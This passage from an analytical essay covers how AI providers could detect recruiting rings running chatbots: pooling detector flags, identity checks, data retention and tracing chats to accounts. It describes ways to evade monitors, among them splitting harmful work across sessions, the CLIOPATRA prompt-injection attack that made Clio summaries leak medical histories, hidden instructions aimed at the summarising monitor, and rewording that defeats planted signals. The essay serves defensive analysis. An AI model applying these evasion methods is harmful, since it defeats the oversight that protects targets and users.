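| Share of chats flagged | 10% | 0.9% | 11% |
| Expected flags in 500 chats | 50 | 4.5 | 55 |
| Deployments with at least 20 flags | About 100 | About 0 | About 1,000 |

The detector still flags 1% of innocent chats overall, but now 10 of every 11 deployments that the provider investigates are lawful. The lawful bots get slightly more flags than the recruiters' bots, so raising the cut-off would increase the lawful share.

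Statisticians have a standard correction for this. If ρ is the correlation between errors in two chats from the same deployment, then *n* chats contain only as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. In the table, ρ for the innocent deployments is about 0.01. The 500 chats are then worth about 80 independent ones, and no number of chats is ever worth more than about 100. Watching for another month would make the provider surer that a dating bot differs from the average customer, which it presumably knew already.

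The probe figures suggest that this is a practical problem, since lawful security conversations triggered that detector 16 times as often as ordinary prompts did. They also suggest that a higher cut-off would help. If those rates held over 500 conversations, a lawful security service would get about 57 flags and an attacker about 369. A cut-off of 20 flags would catch both, but a cut-off of 200 would separate them well, and the provider could set it by studying lawful security services. Pooling works when the detector flags criminals much more often than the innocent customers who most resemble them. Nobody has published that comparison for recruiting.

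A provider should therefore compare dating bots with other dating bots. *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (2026) applies a similar principle to coordinated manipulation. The method first measures whether overall activity departs from a reference, without looking at who took part, and only then checks which accounts keep turning up during those departures. Turning up often is not suspicious by itself. If the reference is poor, the method should give no verdict, and neither should a provider that has seen only three lawful companion apps.

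When the comparison group is inconclusive, the provider needs a different kind of evidence, such as complaints from the people contacted or a link that leads to a known scam site, because more flags from the same detector won't resolve the question.

### Where the provider sees little or nothing

All of these methods require conversations that pass through the provider and that the provider is allowed to examine. If a ring runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own machines, no provider sees the conversations.

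A ban can then achieve little, as a surveillance case from Mali shows. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a single Claude subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, who worked with the country's state intelligence service. The subscriber used Claude to do most of the engineering for Lakana 360, a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls, and can identify people by their voices when they change SIM cards. A language model writes an intelligence dossier on any phone number an official enters. At the operator's request, this part of the system left out the warrant requirement.

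Claude helped design the software but did not analyse the people under surveillance. The finished system runs on the intelligence service's premises and uses local models. Anthropic banned the account, which stopped the consultant's work with Claude, but the system kept running.

Anthropic does not report that anyone used Lakana 360 to recruit people. But a ring could divide its work in the same way, building an agent with a monitored model and running it on an unmonitored one. The monitored model's provider could then notice only while the ring was writing the software, before the conversations began. Even then, code that sends messages and records replies looks much the same for a recruiter as for a dentist's appointment reminders.

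Chocron and colleagues argue that even malicious operators tend to stay with hosted models because these are the most capable and easiest to use. That is a good argument for hacking, where a better model can determine whether a break-in succeeds, but a weaker one for screening, which is mostly small talk. Models from early 2025 could already keep up a friendship for a week, so a ring doesn't need today's best model.

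A provider may also be unable to review past conversations that ran on its own servers. Some business customers have agreements that the provider won't retain their data, and Anthropic excludes trusted organisations with such agreements from Clio. Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want these agreements. The provider can still run a classifier or probe while the model is answering, but it can't review last month's chats when a complaint arrives.

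An account that resells access mixes the chats of many unrelated customers, so a report on the whole account could hide one recruiting agent among hundreds of students and programmers. Clio has helped Anthropic find unauthorised resellers from their traffic. But some companies resell access with permission, and the provider depends on them to know their own customers.

A thief can hide behind a genuine customer in much the same way. Anthropic describes criminals who stole a company's access key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Every check on that account would have led to the company whose key was stolen.

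Deployers can also split their work across conversations, accounts or providers. *Magnet* (2026) tested this by dividing harmful projects into innocent-looking tasks across separate sessions. This worked in several fields and on several families of models, because no single session contained the harmful goal. *Magnet* recommends tracking what a user has gradually obtained from the model instead of judging each session separately.

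Anthropic's report describes an Iranian operator who used free accounts in 16 separate organisations to develop malware and fake login pages. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests but refused less consistently when the operator broke the work into smaller pieces. Anthropic still found the accounts, so splitting the work doesn't always prevent detection.

A recruiting ring has less to gain from splitting up a single conversation, because the model needs the earlier messages to reply sensibly. It could more easily divide its targets among accounts, so that each account had too few chats to stand out. The provider would then have to detect that the accounts run similar prompts, as Clio has done in other cases. If the ring used several providers, as the dating-app studio did, each provider would see only its own share of the chats.

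### Identity checks and stored conversations

Providers could require more of customers, such as an identity check, before letting them deploy an agent. An identity check mainly makes it harder to come back after a ban, because a ring that loses an account can open another in minutes but can't produce a new registered company every day.

Such a check identifies the customer but doesn't show what the agent is for. It would probably have confirmed that the subscriber in Mali was a consultant, and it would not have stopped the thieves with the stolen key. An intelligence service could also pass it by setting up a front company with genuine papers.

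Checks make more sense if they depend on what the agent does. The unofficial wiki jc-aiwiki describes one such scheme, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which lets verified security professionals keep access to capabilities that attackers could misuse. A provider could similarly ask for a company's name and purpose before the company's agent writes to thousands of strangers under a human persona, without checking its other customers. There seem to be no published figures on how many criminals such a scheme keeps out or how many honest customers it turns away.

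Checking a deployer's identity intrudes less on privacy than the face scans that social networks have considered, because it doesn't apply to everyone who talks to the agent. But the provider would hold the deployer's identity documents alongside a record of everything the deployer asked, and a leak could expose both. The risk would be greatest for people who have reason to stay anonymous, such as an exiled journalist building a tool for sources.

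Linking accounts can also mislead a provider. Anthropic noticed that two related surveillance operations in China used the same commercial VPN exit, the point where a VPN's traffic joins the open internet. A shared exit is a useful lead, but many unrelated customers may use the same one. In a Russian case, Anthropic connected nine accounts to a small team that was developing attack drones, but the team had used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. A detector that treated all nine as equally suspicious would have been wrong about how most of them were used.

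To pool 500 chats, the provider has to store something until the 500th arrives. It could store only the number of flags for each deployment and delete the text, which would protect privacy much better. But when a deployment reached the cut-off, the reviewer would have no chats to read and would have to ban it on the count alone, ignore it or start collecting chats from that day. As a compromise, the provider could keep the text for a few weeks and the counts for longer.

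Stored conversations also contain messages from people who never became customers. Somebody who answers a friendly stranger on a dating app hasn't accepted the provider's terms and may not know that a provider is involved. The stored chat could help that person if the stranger is a recruiter, but if it is a lawful companion app, the provider is keeping intimate messages from someone who has done nothing wrong.

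Summaries reduce this exposure but don't remove it. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested an attack on a local copy of Clio using fake chats. These resembled the target's chats, so that Clio would group them together, and contained hidden instructions to include the target's details in the group's description. The test data mixed invented medical chats with real chats on other subjects. An attacker who knew only a person's age, gender and one symptom could extract the person's medical history from up to 65% of the target chats, and the answers the attack produced were almost always right.

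Anthropic acknowledged the risk and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access. It later commissioned an audit from Imperial College London, whose testers could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit didn't consider that outside researchers, or people who know them, could plant chats before a study. They also concede that the main remaining protection is the difficulty of inserting enough fake conversations, possibly millions, into Claude's real traffic.

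The attack concerns the research version of Clio, for which Anthropic promises that employees get no access to raw conversations and that no one analyses individual customers. Safety investigations, by contrast, leave out the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results back to accounts. This is necessary because Anthropic has to identify an account to ban it. The privacy of a wrongly suspected customer then depends on how few people have access and how well Anthropic supervises them.

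A dishonest deployer might also use hidden instructions to influence the model that summarises its chats for safety monitoring. Sumers and colleagues keep the summarising model's exact instructions secret for this reason.

### Connecting a suspicious chat to an account

A platform or a victim may have a suspicious conversation but not know which company's model wrote it. The provider has the same conversation among millions of others and no reason to look at it. *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) describes methods for inferring an agent's underlying model and system prompt from its conversations alone. A platform could use them to decide which provider to ask, or to test whether 20 accounts run the same agent.

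Chocron and colleagues propose a more direct way to connect the two halves, in which an authorised investigator continues the conversation and plants a signal in it. If the deployer is careless, an unusual reference number is enough of a signal, and the provider can search its logs for the exact string. A careful deployer's software might reword incoming messages before the model reads them, so the investigator instead writes with a secretly chosen combination of habits, such as a certain tone and way of asking questions. The provider then searches chats active at that time for the same combination.

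The researchers tested this on 200,000 invented chats of 12 turns each, most of them without a planted signal. They drew combinations from a list of 30 writing habits.

| Habits planted, and number needed for a match | Rewording by the deployer | Marked chats found | Unmarked chats wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 planted, 3 needed | None | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| 5 planted, 3 needed | General paraphrasing | 83.1% | 1.5% |
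| 5 planted, 3 needed | Targeted, by someone who knows the list | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| 9 planted, 6 needed | None | 79.0% | 0.2% |

Wrong matches would be a burden at scale. If 100,000 chats were active at the time, a rate of 1.5% would produce 1,500 innocent matches, and even the strictest setting in the table would produce 200. The investigator could repeat the test later in the same conversation with a new combination. If the errors were independent, the 1.5% setting would then leave only about 22 innocent chats matching both times and still find 93% of the marked ones. The real number of innocent matches would probably be higher, because some people's natural style may match many combinations. The test chats were requests for everyday help, and nobody has tried the method on romance or recruitment chats.

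Targeted rewording defeats the basic setting but can damage the agent's work. With nine planted habits, such rewording made messages about twice as long and removed more than a quarter of their names and numbers. An agent that loses track of a target's name and salary is worse at screening. The method can't trace a model that a ring runs on its own machines, since there is no provider to ask.

This kind of sharing reveals less than sending lists of suspicious customers from company to company, because the provider searches its own logs and the investigator sees no unrelated chats. Chocron and colleagues propose limiting requests to authorised parties, recording each one and having the provider review matches before acting. The provider still has to search the chats of everyone who was active at that time, and a government could use the same procedure to find out who runs a chatbot that helps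 dissidents.

Lists of suspects are quicker to use, and Anthropic says it shares indicators from many of its cases with other companies and the authorities. But such lists also spread mistakes. If one company wrongly flags a lawful dating service and three others ban it because of that flag, all four decisions rest on one piece of evidence. A company that receives a warning should look for its own evidence, and the shared record should show who found what. An honest customer would also need a way to correct the record at every company at once, because an appeal to one would leave the other three bans in place.
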